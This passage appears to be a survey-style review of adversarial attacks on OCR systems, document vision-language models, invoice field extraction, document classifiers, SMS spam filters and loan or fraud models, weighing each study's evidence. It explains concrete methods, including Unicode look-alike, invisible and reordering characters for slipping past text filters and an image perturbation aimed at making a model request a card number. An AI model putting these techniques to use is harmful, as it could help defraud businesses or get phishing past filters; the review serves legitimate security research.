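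The test also used digital images, so it didn't show whether the flipped pixels would still fool the software after printing and photographing. It is good evidence that commercial cheque software of that period had the weakness, and that requiring two readings to agree didn't remove it. It is much weaker evidence of how often an outsider could have exploited it.

### When the software returns only text

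An attacker who can see confidence scores can tell whether a change is helping before the output changes. If a flip lowers the confidence in "4" from 0.95 to 0.93, the attacker has made progress even though the returned text is still "4".

Sun and colleagues had no such scores in their 2026 attack on DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that converts a page directly into formatted text. Their untargeted attack didn't meet the threshold for success on any of the nine English pages they tested. They also set aside four Chinese pages for targeted attacks, which aimed to rewrite a specific field, but the targeted runs they had finished didn't change the model's output.

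Their measure of success, the similarity between the model's transcription and the desired one, probably made targeted rewriting even harder. Suppose a page has 4,000 characters and the attacker wants to change one digit. The original transcription is already 99.975% similar to the desired one, so changing the digit improves the similarity by only 0.025 percentage points, and a misread comma elsewhere cancels that improvement. Until the digit in the transcription changes, the similarity doesn't show whether the model is getting closer to misreading it.

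The attack did cause some severe failures on DeepSeek-OCR's official demonstration pages, which the researchers excluded from their count. On one page, the model got stuck repeating a sentence. Its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters and included parts of the software's instructions to the model. The similarity to the original transcription fell to 0.057, which would still have narrowly missed the threshold of 0.05.

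That score is low partly because the output was longer than the original transcription. Even if the output had contained the whole original, the similarity could not have exceeded 0.44. But the score means that only about 1,000 characters matched, or 13% of the original, so most of the page was lost. In a targeted run on another demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters, but the requested phrase did not appear.

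A company could easily notice a transcription that is four times the usual length or a quarter of it, so these failures are close to useless to someone trying to get a false invoice paid. They could still disrupt a business that has to process every page.

The pilot doesn't show that DeepSeek-OCR is robust. It covered very few pages and allowed at most 181 queries per page, whereas a successful attack on a cheque took more than 10,000. Sun and colleagues also hadn't yet run the planned comparisons with random noise, blur and compression, or repeated queries on clean pages to measure how much the output varies when the input doesn't change. The settings were fairly realistic, however, since every image went through JPEG compression at quality 95 before it reached the model.

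### Models that correct what they read

Unlike Tesseract, newer OCR models rely on the preceding words as well as the image. This lets them fill in a letter of "problem" that a smudge has made unreadable, but it can also make them return words that aren't on the page.

Lee, Mohta and colleagues measured this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* with 1,706 documents in which they had deliberately misspelled some words. They scrambled the inner letters, replaced letters with similar-looking ones (turning "standard" into "stsnbard") or replaced the whole word with random letters. A correct transcription had to keep the misspelling, and they instructed the models not to add text that wasn't in the document.

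Replacing letters with similar-looking ones lowered word-level accuracy on scientific papers by 12 to 14 percentage points for two general-purpose Qwen3-VL models, 2 to 8 points for models specialised in OCR, and 0.2 points for Tesseract. When the larger Qwen model failed to copy a misspelled word, it returned the correct original 80% of the time, even though that word appeared nowhere in the image. With random letters, this happened less than 1% of the time, because there was nothing left to guess the original word from.

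*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in DeepSeek-OCR. The model corrected "ayreadl" to "already", which is probably what most users want. But it also read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected", and turned "Squeaker" into "Square". Such errors are harder to spot than garbled text because they are ordinary words.

They then removed all help from language by filling whole pages with random strings of letters:

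| Model | Precision on ordinary text | Precision on random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, most compressed mode | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, "Base" mode | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR (3 billion parameters) | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5, a chain of separate steps | 94.4% | 89.5% |

DeepSeek-OCR's modes differ in how much they compress the image before the model turns it into text. When less visual detail remains, the model has to infer more of the text from context. PaddleOCR-v5's score shows that most of the random letters were legible, so difficult images alone don't explain the large drops in the other models.

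Liang and colleagues' results show that a model like DeepSeek-OCR can score very well on normal documents and still be unreliable when the text is unpredictable. The results don't establish their conclusion that most of the model's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from guessing. The model may well use the image and the context together on ordinary text, and its failure without context doesn't show how much each contributed.

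Neither study used adversarial perturbations, so applying their results to attacks is partly guesswork. A model's tendency to correct words should help against an untargeted attack that damages a few letters, because the model can restore them. It should help much less when the attacker's word fits the sentence as well as the original does, as with the antonyms that Song and Shmatikov chose.

It also doesn't guarantee that a model can cope with visual tricks that people see through easily. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 383 images of rotated, mirrored, low-contrast and otherwise awkward text. The best general-purpose model they tested answered only 45% of the questions about the text correctly.

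Amounts and account numbers are the most worrying case because they are hard to predict from context. An invoice number is closer to Liang and colleagues' random strings than to an English sentence, although they tested only letters and didn't examine dense tables. A model trained on English can correct "Tota1" to "Total", but that training gives it no basis for choosing $401 over $701, and a wrong guess would look as normal as the right amount.

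## Changing the fields extracted from invoices, receipts and forms

Invoice software usually needs a few fields rather than a transcript of the page. Pintore and colleagues tested whether perturbing an invoice can change the fields extracted by Pix2Struct and Donut, the two small OCR-free models. They used 1,000 pages from PFL-DocVQA, a collection of real invoice documents, each with five questions and their correct answers. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the question in advance.

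They rebuilt each model's resizing and normalisation steps in differentiable form so that gradients could reach the original pixels. They rounded the pixels to whole brightness levels after every PGD step, saved the finished page as a file and gave it to an unmodified public copy of the model. Their successful attacks therefore survived saving and resizing, but they didn't test printing or scanning.

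### A loss that matches the attacker's goal

In early trials, the ordinary loss stopped improving before the model returned the chosen answer. Pintore and colleagues replaced it with a loss based on logits. For a target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k z_t[k] - z_t[y_t]\Big)$$

where $z_t[k]$ is the logit of token *k* at position *t*. Each term measures how far the target token trails the model's current favourite. If the target token is already the favourite, the term is zero and the attack leaves that position alone.

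Suppose the target has two tokens, and compare two perturbed versions of a page:

| | First target token | Its strongest rival | Second target token | Its strongest rival | Ordinary loss | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| Version B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.35 | 0 |

The model returns the target only for version B, where both tokens lead, yet the ordinary loss is lower for version A. An attacker using the ordinary loss can therefore waste effort making a token more probable when it already leads. This may be why the ordinary loss stalled, although the paper doesn't test the cause. But the logit loss drops to zero as soon as the target leads by any margin, so a small later change to the image might reverse the result.

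The paper describes the stall as affecting every model, but its Pix2Struct attacks use the ordinary loss and almost always work. The problem seems to have mattered mainly for Donut. The paper gives no success rate for Donut with the ordinary loss, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### One false answer

Pintore and colleagues first changed the answer to a single question by perturbing either the whole page or only a patch in the bottom-right corner. Each side of the patch is 15% as long as the page's shorter side, so the patch covers about 1.7% of a 1,024 by 768 page.

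| Model | Area changed | Budget | PGD steps | Chosen answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Whole page | 8 levels | 20 | nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct | Corner patch | 96 levels | 25 | almost 100% |
| Donut | Whole page | 32 levels | 100 | just under 80% |
| Donut | Corner patch | 96 levels | 100 | under 20% |

Donut was much harder to control, even with a whole-page perturbation budget four times as large and five times as many steps. The Pix2Struct result is still striking because a patch in a corner of the page was enough to fool the model.

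However, the researchers' target answers were five fixed phrases rather than amounts: "No Answer", "Unclear", "Retry", "Try later" and "I won't tell you". When there was only one question, the target was always "No Answer". Software that receives "No Answer" instead of a total would probably send the invoice to a clerk, so these successful attacks would delay a payment rather than redirect it.

Pintore and colleagues say that the method extends to any text, including a fraudulent amount, and their opening figure illustrates a patch changing an answer about a synthetic invoice. The paper gives no success rate for false amounts. They could be easier to produce than "No Answer", since 7,250.00 shares most of its characters with the printed 1,250.00, but the result for "No Answer" alone can't show whether they are.

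The two models also score only 51% and 41% on clean inputs, which is too low for a company to pay invoices automatically based on their answers. A model with low confidence in the right answer may be easier to push towards a wrong one, so the attack success rates might not carry over to more accurate models.

### Several false answers at once

An attacker may have to change more than one field, and keep the changes consistent, for a fraud to be convincing. If only the total changes, for example, it no longer matches the line items, and a routine check can catch the difference.

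Pintore and colleagues targeted several questions at once by searching for one perturbation that lowered the sum of the questions' losses. They counted a success only if every targeted answer matched exactly, so success becomes rarer with more questions even if the attack works equally well on each one. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of matching, two would both match 64% of the time and five would all match 33% of the time.

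The success rate on Donut was far lower, close to zero for just two answers, so the goals must interfere with each other. A pixel change that pushes one answer towards "No Answer" may push another away from "Unclear", and the budget limits how much the attacker can compensate elsewhere.

The design of Donut may make this worse. It encodes the page separately from the question, so one encoded page has to produce a different false answer for each question. Pix2Struct processes the page with the question printed above it, which could let the same pixels have different effects for different questions. The attack's success rate fell more gradually on Pix2Struct than on Donut as the number of answers grew. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

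The untargeted attack, called "denial of answer" in the paper, took only one PGD step. Its success rates were high when one answer had to be wrong and lower when several did. These rates are hard to interpret because at least 49% of Pix2Struct's answers and 59% of Donut's were wrong even without an attack, so they would have counted as successes.

The same problem affects the claim that the attacks did little damage to the other answers on the page. The damage formula counts every wrong answer to an untargeted question, so it should give at least 49% and 59% even on clean pages. The paper reports low values, so the researchers probably compared the answers with the models' own earlier answers.

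### Questions the attacker didn't expect

An attacker may not know exactly how the software words its questions. Pintore and colleagues found that a perturbation optimised for several questions did not also spoil the answers to others. This was a weak test, because they had at most four questions per page to optimise on while leaving one for testing, and they took only a single step.

With many more questions and steps, the effect can spread to questions that weren't used in the optimisation. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied a protective use of perturbations, in which a person alters a photograph so that a model won't reveal private details. They attacked BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, with a budget of 16 levels and 1,650 steps, using 20% of their privacy questions for the optimisation. BLIP-2 then answered "Unknown" to 93% of all the privacy questions.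 Even if the attack worked on every question used in the optimisation, it must also have worked on at least 91% of the rest.

The same images left 92% of the answers to harmless questions almost unchanged, so a perturbation can selectively block one type of question. But Bai and colleagues needed only a single reply that worked for every privacy question, whereas a fraudster would need a specific false value for each field.

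### Systems that combine text, position and image

In systems with a separate OCR step, Nguyen Tien and Le attacked the layout model, mainly LayoutLMv3, which uses the page image as well as the recognised text and bounding boxes. They used FUNSD (scanned forms), CORD and SROIE (both receipts), and DocVQA (questions about documents).

For the first three collections, the researchers measured the loss in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items that the model finds. The table gives this loss in points when each box covers a whole line of text. "Random" and "PGD" refer to how the researchers moved the boxes. The text edits are random in both cases.

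| What changed | FUNSD, random | FUNSD, PGD | CORD, random | CORD, PGD | SROIE, random | SROIE, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.9 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Boxes and the pixels inside them | 16.2 | 13.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| The same, plus blur, noise or a similar effect | 17.8 | 14.4 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Text | 7.3 | – | 7.1 | – | 20.8 | – |
| Boxes and text | 16.6 | 22.8 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 26.1 |
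| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.9 | 29.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 23.4 | 28.2 |

Box positions are whole numbers, so they have no useful gradient. Nguyen Tien and Le therefore trained a small network to recover each box from the layout model's internal representation of the text. They used PGD to change that representation, recovered the new boxes with the network, and moved any that broke the overlap limit until they met it. After ten steps, they kept the allowed version that did the most damage.

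The largest loss was 29.2 points, on FUNSD, but random box movements caused a loss of 28.9 points, so this result is not strong evidence for the attack. When the boxes and their pixels moved together on FUNSD, random movement did more damage than PGD. On each receipt collection, optimisation added about 5 points to the loss from the combined attack. The advantage of optimisation is clearest when the boxes can hardly move. With a minimum overlap of 90%, PGD on the boxes alone lowered the FUNSD score by 6.5 points, compared with 0.5 for random movement.

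The overlap limit also helps to explain why attacks on whole lines did more damage than attacks on single words. If a box of width *w* moves sideways by *s*, its overlap with the original, measured as shared area divided by combined area, is

$$\frac{w - s}{w + s}$$

At the main limit of 0.6, a box can move by a quarter of its width. A word 40 pixels wide can therefore move 10 pixels, while a line 400 pixels wide can move 100, perhaps far enough to line up with the wrong label. On FUNSD, perturbing only the boxes with PGD lowered performance by 13.3 points for lines but only about 1.3 for words. Nguyen Tien and Le attribute this gap to lines containing more text, which is compatible with the explanation that line boxes can move farther.

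Whether text or position matters more depends on the documents. Forms rely heavily on layout, and moving the boxes with PGD hurt results on FUNSD more than changing a tenth of the characters did. On both receipt collections, the text edits did more damage. On DocVQA, text edits lowered the answer score by 34.5 points, while random box movements lowered it by 0.1. The paper concludes that field extraction depends mainly on layout and question answering on text, but the receipt results don't fit that conclusion.

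Adding Unicode combining marks, such as accents, which software draws on top of the preceding letter, did more damage than replacing characters at random. The marks lowered LayoutLMv3's score by 16.8 points on FUNSD and 22.4 on CORD, compared with 7.3 and 7.1 for random replacements. The researchers chose the marks with a genetic search but made the replacements at random, so some of the difference may come from the search.

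### Who could move the boxes

A sender can make these changes directly only if the software reads a PDF's text layer instead of using OCR. Otherwise, making them requires access to the customer's system between the OCR step and the layout model. An intruder with that access could probably replace the recognised total, which would be simpler than moving boxes and hoping for a useful error.

A sender who has the right model's weights can still disturb the layout step through the pixels. In their attack on the parser MinerU2.5, Han and colleagues separated the damage to the layout from the damage to the text. They measured errors by edit distance, where 0 is a perfect transcription and higher values are worse. The attacked watermark produced an average distance of 0.85 on 200 sampled pages. The distance fell to 0.07 when they restored the clean page's layout decisions but kept the attacked pixels,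 and was 0.84 when they restored the clean pixels but kept the attacked layout.

On 37 of the pages, the layout step found no regions. This would stop an invoice from being processed, but a missing page is far easier to notice than a wrong total. The experiment shows that changing pixels can cause the kind of damage that Nguyen Tien and Le caused by moving boxes directly, but not that a sender can make software assign a chosen amount to a chosen field.

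### Larger vision-language models

Size alone doesn't protect a model from an attacker who has its weights. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) forced four open vision-language models to return sentences the researchers had chosen. They reported an average success rate of about 90% across 500 test cases, which combined ten images, ten target sentences and five prompts.

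Ordinary PGD had failed on one of these models, LLaVA. Wang and colleagues blamed this partly on the projection step, which abruptly cuts off changes that exceed the budget. They replaced it with a smooth formula. If *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest brightness allowed for a pixel, its new value is

$$x' = a + \frac{b - a}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The attacker adjusts *z*, which can take any value, while *x′* always stays between *a* and *b*. For a pixel at 120 with a budget of 8, *a* is 112 and *b* is 128. Setting *z* to 0 gives the original 120, and setting it to 2 gives about 126. The attack also used Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over several steps and adapts the step size for each pixel.

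This result affects how to interpret the low success rates on Donut. Pintore and colleagues used PGD, so some of their failures may reflect the search method rather than real resistance in the model. Their attacker knows everything about the model, but their figures may still not be an upper bound, because a better optimiser might succeed more often with the same knowledge.

Wang and colleagues used photographs rather than invoices, and their targets were sentences such as "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together." They used GPT-4o to judge whether the target had influenced the response. This is a looser test than an exact match, and one wrong digit would matter in an invoice amount. The researchers also found longer targets harder to produce, though an amount is shorter than most of their sentences.

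In another test, which is closer to changing a single fact, they asked the models whether an object was present in a photograph that did contain it. The models wrongly answered no in at most 7% of cases without a perturbation, and in at least 98.9% with changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. But the attacker only had to change a yes to a no, whereas a false total has to contain particular digits.

Han and colleagues have stronger evidence on documents, but only for untargeted attacks. Their watermark made Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) give wrong or missing answers to 96.8% of the DocVQA questions that it had answered correctly on clean pages. The figure for InternVL2.5 (8 billion parameters), another open model, was 71.9%. Both models answered more than 85% of the questions exactly on clean pages, so poor reading doesn't explain the attack's success.

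The attack works without knowing the questions because it targets an earlier stage, when the model turns the page into a list of vectors. The attacker makes each vector as unlike its clean version as possible, so every later answer relies on damaged information. This causes errors efficiently, but the attacker can't control which ones. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" instead of 26,761.

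When Han and colleagues placed nearly all of the watermark in the background instead of over the text, it still succeeded on 99% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL, but on only 22% for InternVL2.5. They suggest that the results differ because InternVL2.5 divides an image into separate tiles, whereas in Qwen2.5-VL a change in one part of the page may affect the rest more easily.

Resizing pages to at most 1,280 pixels on the longer side cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 17% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 72% to 49% on InternVL2.5. Optimising the watermark for several sizes brought the rates back up to 33% and 64%.

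*VisInject* (2026) also reports an attack that disrupted a model without controlling it. The attacker altered an image of a shipping bill to make DeepSeek-VL-1.3B return the phrase "tell me your card number" when asked about it. The model never returned the phrase, but it described the bill as a payment receipt and invented account and bank details. Those details could do harm if software stored them, but the attacker couldn't have used them to receive a payment.

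### Blur, distortion and other ordinary damage

Newer models cope fairly well with image damage that isn't optimised to fool them. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) built the OCR-Robust benchmark for *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* and tested 18 systems on it, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The benchmark has 812 questions about images, 75 of them about receipts. The researchers applied two kinds of blur, a wavy distortion, shifted colours and artificial snow, each at three strengths.

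Under whichever of these 15 conditions reduced their accuracy most, the systems kept an average of 83% of their clean-image accuracy on a group made up mostly of documents, receipts and other text, and 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Gemini 3 Flash kept 92% on the first group and 86% on the second. A small Qwen3-VL model with extended reasoning was more accurate than Gemini on clean images from the second group (78% against 72%), but kept only 62% of that accuracy in its worst condition.

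Shifted colours were one of the main causes of the larger losses. This makes sense for charts, where colour may be the only way to tell two lines apart. An invoice has features of both groups, since its supplier name and date are ordinary text but its line items usually form a table. Losses on the fields that matter most in a payment may therefore be larger than the average for documents.

These scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists an attacker. Random noise inside Han and colleagues' watermark caused few errors, while optimised changes of similar strength made the same model fail almost completely. Cheng and colleagues also chose distortions that separated strong systems from weak ones, and they don't claim to simulate real scans.

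Separating OCR from the model that answers the question didn't make the systems more reliable overall. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 61% of the clean questions in the first group when it saw the image, but 53% when it received text from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, an OCR model. For charts, tables and diagrams, its accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. In the worst condition, the two-model system kept a smaller share of its accuracy than GPT-5.1 alone on the first group, and a slightly larger share on charts, tables and diagrams. Cheng and colleagues tested only one OCR model, so a better one might narrow the gap.

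## Changing the category a document or record is given

Software usually has to decide what kind of document it has before it extracts any fields. Other software decides whether a message is spam, a payment is fraudulent or a loan is too risky. To change one of these decisions, an attacker only has to move a score across a boundary, not produce a particular string of digits. How much the attacker may change is harder to define, because a limit in brightness levels makes sense for a page image but not for a text message or a loan application.

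### Page images

Large companies use classifiers to sort incoming customer documents into ID cards, invoices, tax notices and so on. The category usually determines which team or program handles the file next. A supplier whose invoice lands in the wrong queue may get paid late, and a forged ID card in the wrong queue may miss the checks for ID cards. The sender can alter any pixel in the file by up to the usual limit per pixel.

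In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023) tested document image classifiers at the French bank Crédit Agricole. They reduced RVL-CDIP pages to 240 by 240 pixels and used them to train two image models, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet50, which don't use OCR. They then used the models' weights to attack 1,000 test pages from the 16 categories, and counted an attack as successful if the model assigned the page to any wrong category.

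The table gives the percentage of pages classified correctly with a budget of 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels out of 255. BIM, the basic iterative method, works like PGD. MIM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. Both attacks took 20 steps here.

| Model and defence | No attack | One step | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, none | 90.8 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
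| EfficientNet, greyscale | 90.8 | 26.2 | 76.9 | 16.8 |
| EfficientNet, JPEG | 86.8 | 17.6 | 78.8 | 6.7 |
| EfficientNet, adversarial training | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| ResNet, none | 89.0 | 25.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| ResNet, greyscale | 89.0 | 26.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| ResNet, JPEG | 86.1 | 34.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 84.4 |

Without a defence, both models misclassified almost every page. Attacks limited to an overall (L2) change of 2 were nearly as damaging to EfficientNet, which got at most 1.7% of pages right under the iterated attacks. Spread evenly over the three colour channels, a change of that size is only about 1.2 levels per value.

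The apparent protection that greyscale conversion and JPEG compression give EfficientNet against BIM is probably due to a failure of the attack. With greyscale, one large step reduced accuracy to 26.2%, while BIM's 20 smaller steps within the same perturbation budget left it at 76.9%. An iterated attack that works properly should do at least as much damage as a single step. MIM, which differs from BIM only by adding momentum, reduced accuracy to 16.8%.

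Greyscale conversion also removes little, because the pages are already grey. Averaging the colour channels can remove only colour tints that the attack has added, so it does not affect a perturbation that changes all three channels equally.

### Whether the trained defence would hold

Adversarial training gave much more consistent results. Fronteau and colleagues used BIM to perturb every training page anew in each pass through the data. The resulting models kept 84% to 88% accuracy under all three attacks in the table, and their accuracy without an attack fell by less than 2 percentage points.

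That loss is surprisingly small. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, an adversarially trained classifier lost about 20 points under attack, although the perturbation budgets aren't directly comparable. Fronteau and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training seems far more effective on documents than on photographs.

A plausible reason is that the classifier has to rely on the layout, such as the blocks of text and the white space between them. At 240 pixels per side, 10-point type on a letter-size page is about 3 pixels high, too small for the model or a person to read. Ink and paper typically differ by well over 100 levels, so a change of 5 levels can't hide a paragraph or create one.

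However, the tests are too weak to show that the robustness is real. All three attacks follow the same kind of gradient, and one of them was also used in training. Fronteau and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients.

The paper did test SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's category scores instead of using its gradients. Under this attack, the adversarially trained models still classified 88.0% and 85.1% of pages correctly. But SPSA is not a demanding test, because it left the undefended ResNet with 39.7% accuracy, while BIM and MIM left it with less than 1%. The paper gives SPSA's budget as 0.10 in one place and 0.02 in another. SPSA took about 40 times as long as BIM and produced blurry, darkened pages that a clerk might notice.

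A stronger attack would probably lower the 84% to 88% somewhat, but not close to zero, because the training used an iterated attack and the budget is small. A larger budget could change this. The test pages add some uncertainty, since RVL-CDIP has many wrong labels and, as Larson, Lim and Leach (2023) found, its training and test pages overlap heavily. The models may therefore do worse, with or without an attack, on pages unlike those they were trained on.

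### Stamps

An attacker can confine the change to one part of the page. The attack in *Position-Aware Stamp-Like Adversarial Attack for Document Classification* (Pintor, Dong, Kang and Karatzas, 2025) uses a patch that looks like a rubber stamp. Like any visible patch, it is limited mainly by whether a clerk would find it odd.

The researchers varied the colour, size, shape and position of the stamps on RVL-CDIP pages. Stamps lowered the classifiers' accuracy, and their position strongly affected how much. The attack can use the gradient to change the pixels inside a stamp but not to choose where to put it on the page, so it needs a separate search for the position. Pintor's training procedure repeatedly updates the position along with the pattern.

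Unlike this attack, the corner patch that Pintore and colleagues used against Pix2Struct and Donut stayed in one place. Some of the failures against Donut might therefore be due to a poor location, although making a classifier pick any wrong category is also much easier than making a model return a chosen answer. A fraudster couldn't use every location available to the search, because a stamp over the total or the supplier's address could fool the classifier and still make a clerk reject the invoice.

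### Text

Text classifiers filter spam, detect abusive messages and route customer mail. If a classifier mistakes a phishing message for ordinary mail, an employee may act on it. The sender controls every character but has to keep the message readable, so researchers often measure the size of a perturbation by counting the altered characters, rather than by measuring changes in pixel brightness as they would for an image.

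A simple spam filter might add up weights for the words in its vocabulary and subtract 2.0 from the total. If "verify" adds 1.4, "urgent" 1.3 and "account" 0.8, a message with all three words scores 1.5, which corresponds to a spam probability of 82%. If the sender replaces the "e" in "verify" and "urgent" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, the message looks unchanged on the screen, but neither word matches the vocabulary any more. The score drops to −1.2 and the spam probability to 23%.

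Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied four changes of this kind in *Bad Characters* (2021). All four use Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, to make the text a model receives differ from the text a screen displays.

| Change | On the screen | In the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | paypal | The same word with a Cyrillic "а", which may become a rare or unknown token |
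| Invisible character | refund | "ref", an invisible character, "und" |
| Reordering mark | account 1234 | "account", a mark that reverses the display order, "4321" |
| Deletion character | fool | "fo", an extra letter, a backspace, "ol" |

An invisible character inside a word can break the word into tokens that rarely appeared together in the model's training data, and some models replace characters outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. Reordering instead gives the model ordinary characters in the wrong order. In Boucher and colleagues' example, a translation program changed the account number in a payment instruction from 1234 to 4321.

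Characters have no gradient to follow, and the attack doesn't use the model's weights. Boucher and colleagues instead used differential evolution, a search that starts with 32 random sets of changes. Each set is a list of numbers that encode what to insert and where. The search makes a new candidate from three existing ones:

$$\hat{p} = p_a + F\,(p_b - p_c)$$

If the three candidates put a character at positions 12, 40 and 20, and *F* is 0.5, the new position is 12 + 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 22. The search mixes such numbers into an existing candidate and keeps the new version if it damages the model's output at least as much as the old one did. Ten rounds take roughly 350 queries, whereas an attack on one cheque needed more than 10,000.

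In one example, five extra letters, each followed by a backspace, lowered a toxicity classifier's score for an insult from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, five invisible characters lowered a model's estimate that two sentences contradicted each other from 99.8% to 0.3%. These are selected examples, but Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, including commercial ones from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four changes. A single insertion could reduce performance significantly, and three were enough to make most models useless.

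The attack works only if the characters reach the model. A scanned page contains no invisible characters, and OCR will usually turn a Cyrillic "а" in an English word into the Latin letter. Emails, web forms and the text layers of PDFs can carry these characters, which is how the Unicode marks in Nguyen Tien and Le's tests could reach a form reader. Deletion characters are harder to use because most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard. A company can remove or replace suspicious characters before classification, but a blanket ban would damage text in languages that need them.

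The evidence that criminals use such characters is clearer than the evidence that they use pixel perturbations. Boucher and colleagues mention a 2018 discussion among developers of the SpamAssassin filter about invisible characters in extortion emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign in which attackers put invisible characters in malicious links to get past Office 365. The attackers may have inserted the characters by hand or by a fixed rule, since the trick doesn't require an optimised search.

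### Spam filters in 2026

Spam filters still have this weakness. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three messaging apps, three commercial text-filtering services and several downloadable spam classifiers. They sent messages to the apps from a phone with a new SIM card, so no filter could rely on the sender's history, and kept only the changes to the messages that survived delivery as real texts.

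Every system missed more than 5% of spam before any attack, and all were vulnerable to altered messages. This test was more realistic than running a model on a laboratory computer, which doesn't show whether the altered characters would get through the phone network intact. It didn't cover the operators' own filters, which can also use routing data and the sender's reputation.

Salman and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on altered messages. The training protected almost completely against new attacks of the same type but much less against other types, such as look-alike letters. The document classifiers of Fronteau and colleagues may have the same weakness, since they were trained and tested on closely related attacks.

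A group of different classifiers did better when it flagged a message even if only a minority of its members classified it as spam. But this rule also caused more false alarms, which matters if the filter handles one-time passwords from a bank.

### Why rows of data need different limits

A bank's software may receive a payment or loan application as a row of fields, such as amount, date, income and card type. It then approves the payment, blocks it or sends it to an investigator. An attack on an image can be limited to a change of 8 levels per pixel because every pixel has the same scale. A single limit doesn't work for the fields in a record, because adding 8 to a loan amount is trivial, adding 8 to the number of missed payments is significant, and adding 8 to a card type is meaningless.

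Researchers often make numeric fields comparable by rescaling them so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much a field normally varies. An attack can still produce an impossible record. Software commonly stores a category as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Changing the Visa and Mastercard columns by 0.1 each could produce a card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard.

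Fields can also depend on one another. A borrower's number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, and the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount *P*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{P\,r\,(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

Applicants control only some fields. A borrower can choose the loan amount and may be able to exaggerate their income, but can't edit a credit bureau's records.

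A small change to a record doesn't have to be invisible, because the bank has no earlier version to compare it with. *CaFA* (2025) therefore stresses the cost to the attacker. A thief who charges 700 to a stolen card instead of 900 to avoid an alert gives up 200, but a smaller numerical change to another field might cost him more.

### A loan that crosses the threshold

Suppose a lender rejects applications with an estimated default probability of 20% or more. A borrower asks for 15,000 over 36 months at 1% interest per month, and the model estimates 20.6%. No field may change by more than 0.1 standard deviations, which is 900 for the loan amount, 30 for the instalment and 0.05 for the number of overdue accounts.

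| | Original application | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 15,000 | 14,100 | 14,100 |
| Monthly instalment | 498.21 | 468.21 | 468.32 |
| Overdue accounts | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Housing | Rents | 90% rents, 10% owns | Rents |
| Estimated default probability | 20.6% | 17.8% | 19.3% |
| Result | Rejected | Invalid record | Approved |

In the calculation for the last column, a probability of 20.6% corresponds to a score of −1.35. Suppose the model adds 0.30 to the score for each standard deviation of the loan amount and 0.50 for each standard deviation of the instalment. Lowering both by 0.1 standard deviations reduces the score by 0.08 to −1.43, which corresponds to 19.3%. The borrower chose only the loan amount, and the formula determined the instalment.

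The attack that ignores the rules reaches a lower probability, but a basic check would reject the record because nobody has 0.95 overdue accounts. If a researcher ran only this attack and then discarded invalid records, the model would look safe, even though a valid change can get the loan approved.

The example is mild because a slightly smaller loan really is slightly safer, and the reduction helps only applicants very close to the threshold. A neural network's score can shift much more sharply around some records, so a change of the same size may reverse decisions that were not close to the threshold.

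### Measured attacks on fraud and loan models

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, by Cartella and colleagues, addressed fraud detection in 2021. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) cite it among several papers showing that attackers can adapt to fraud models, but argue that these studies are hard to compare because they use different data and methods. Their benchmark uses four public datasets, three of which have rules the researchers could check.

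Researchers attacked a small neural network with CAPGD, a version of PGD for tabular data. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes CAPGD and two alternatives, MOEVA and CAA. MOEVA searches for a successful change without using gradients, while trying to keep the change small and the record valid. CAA combines CAPGD and MOEVA.

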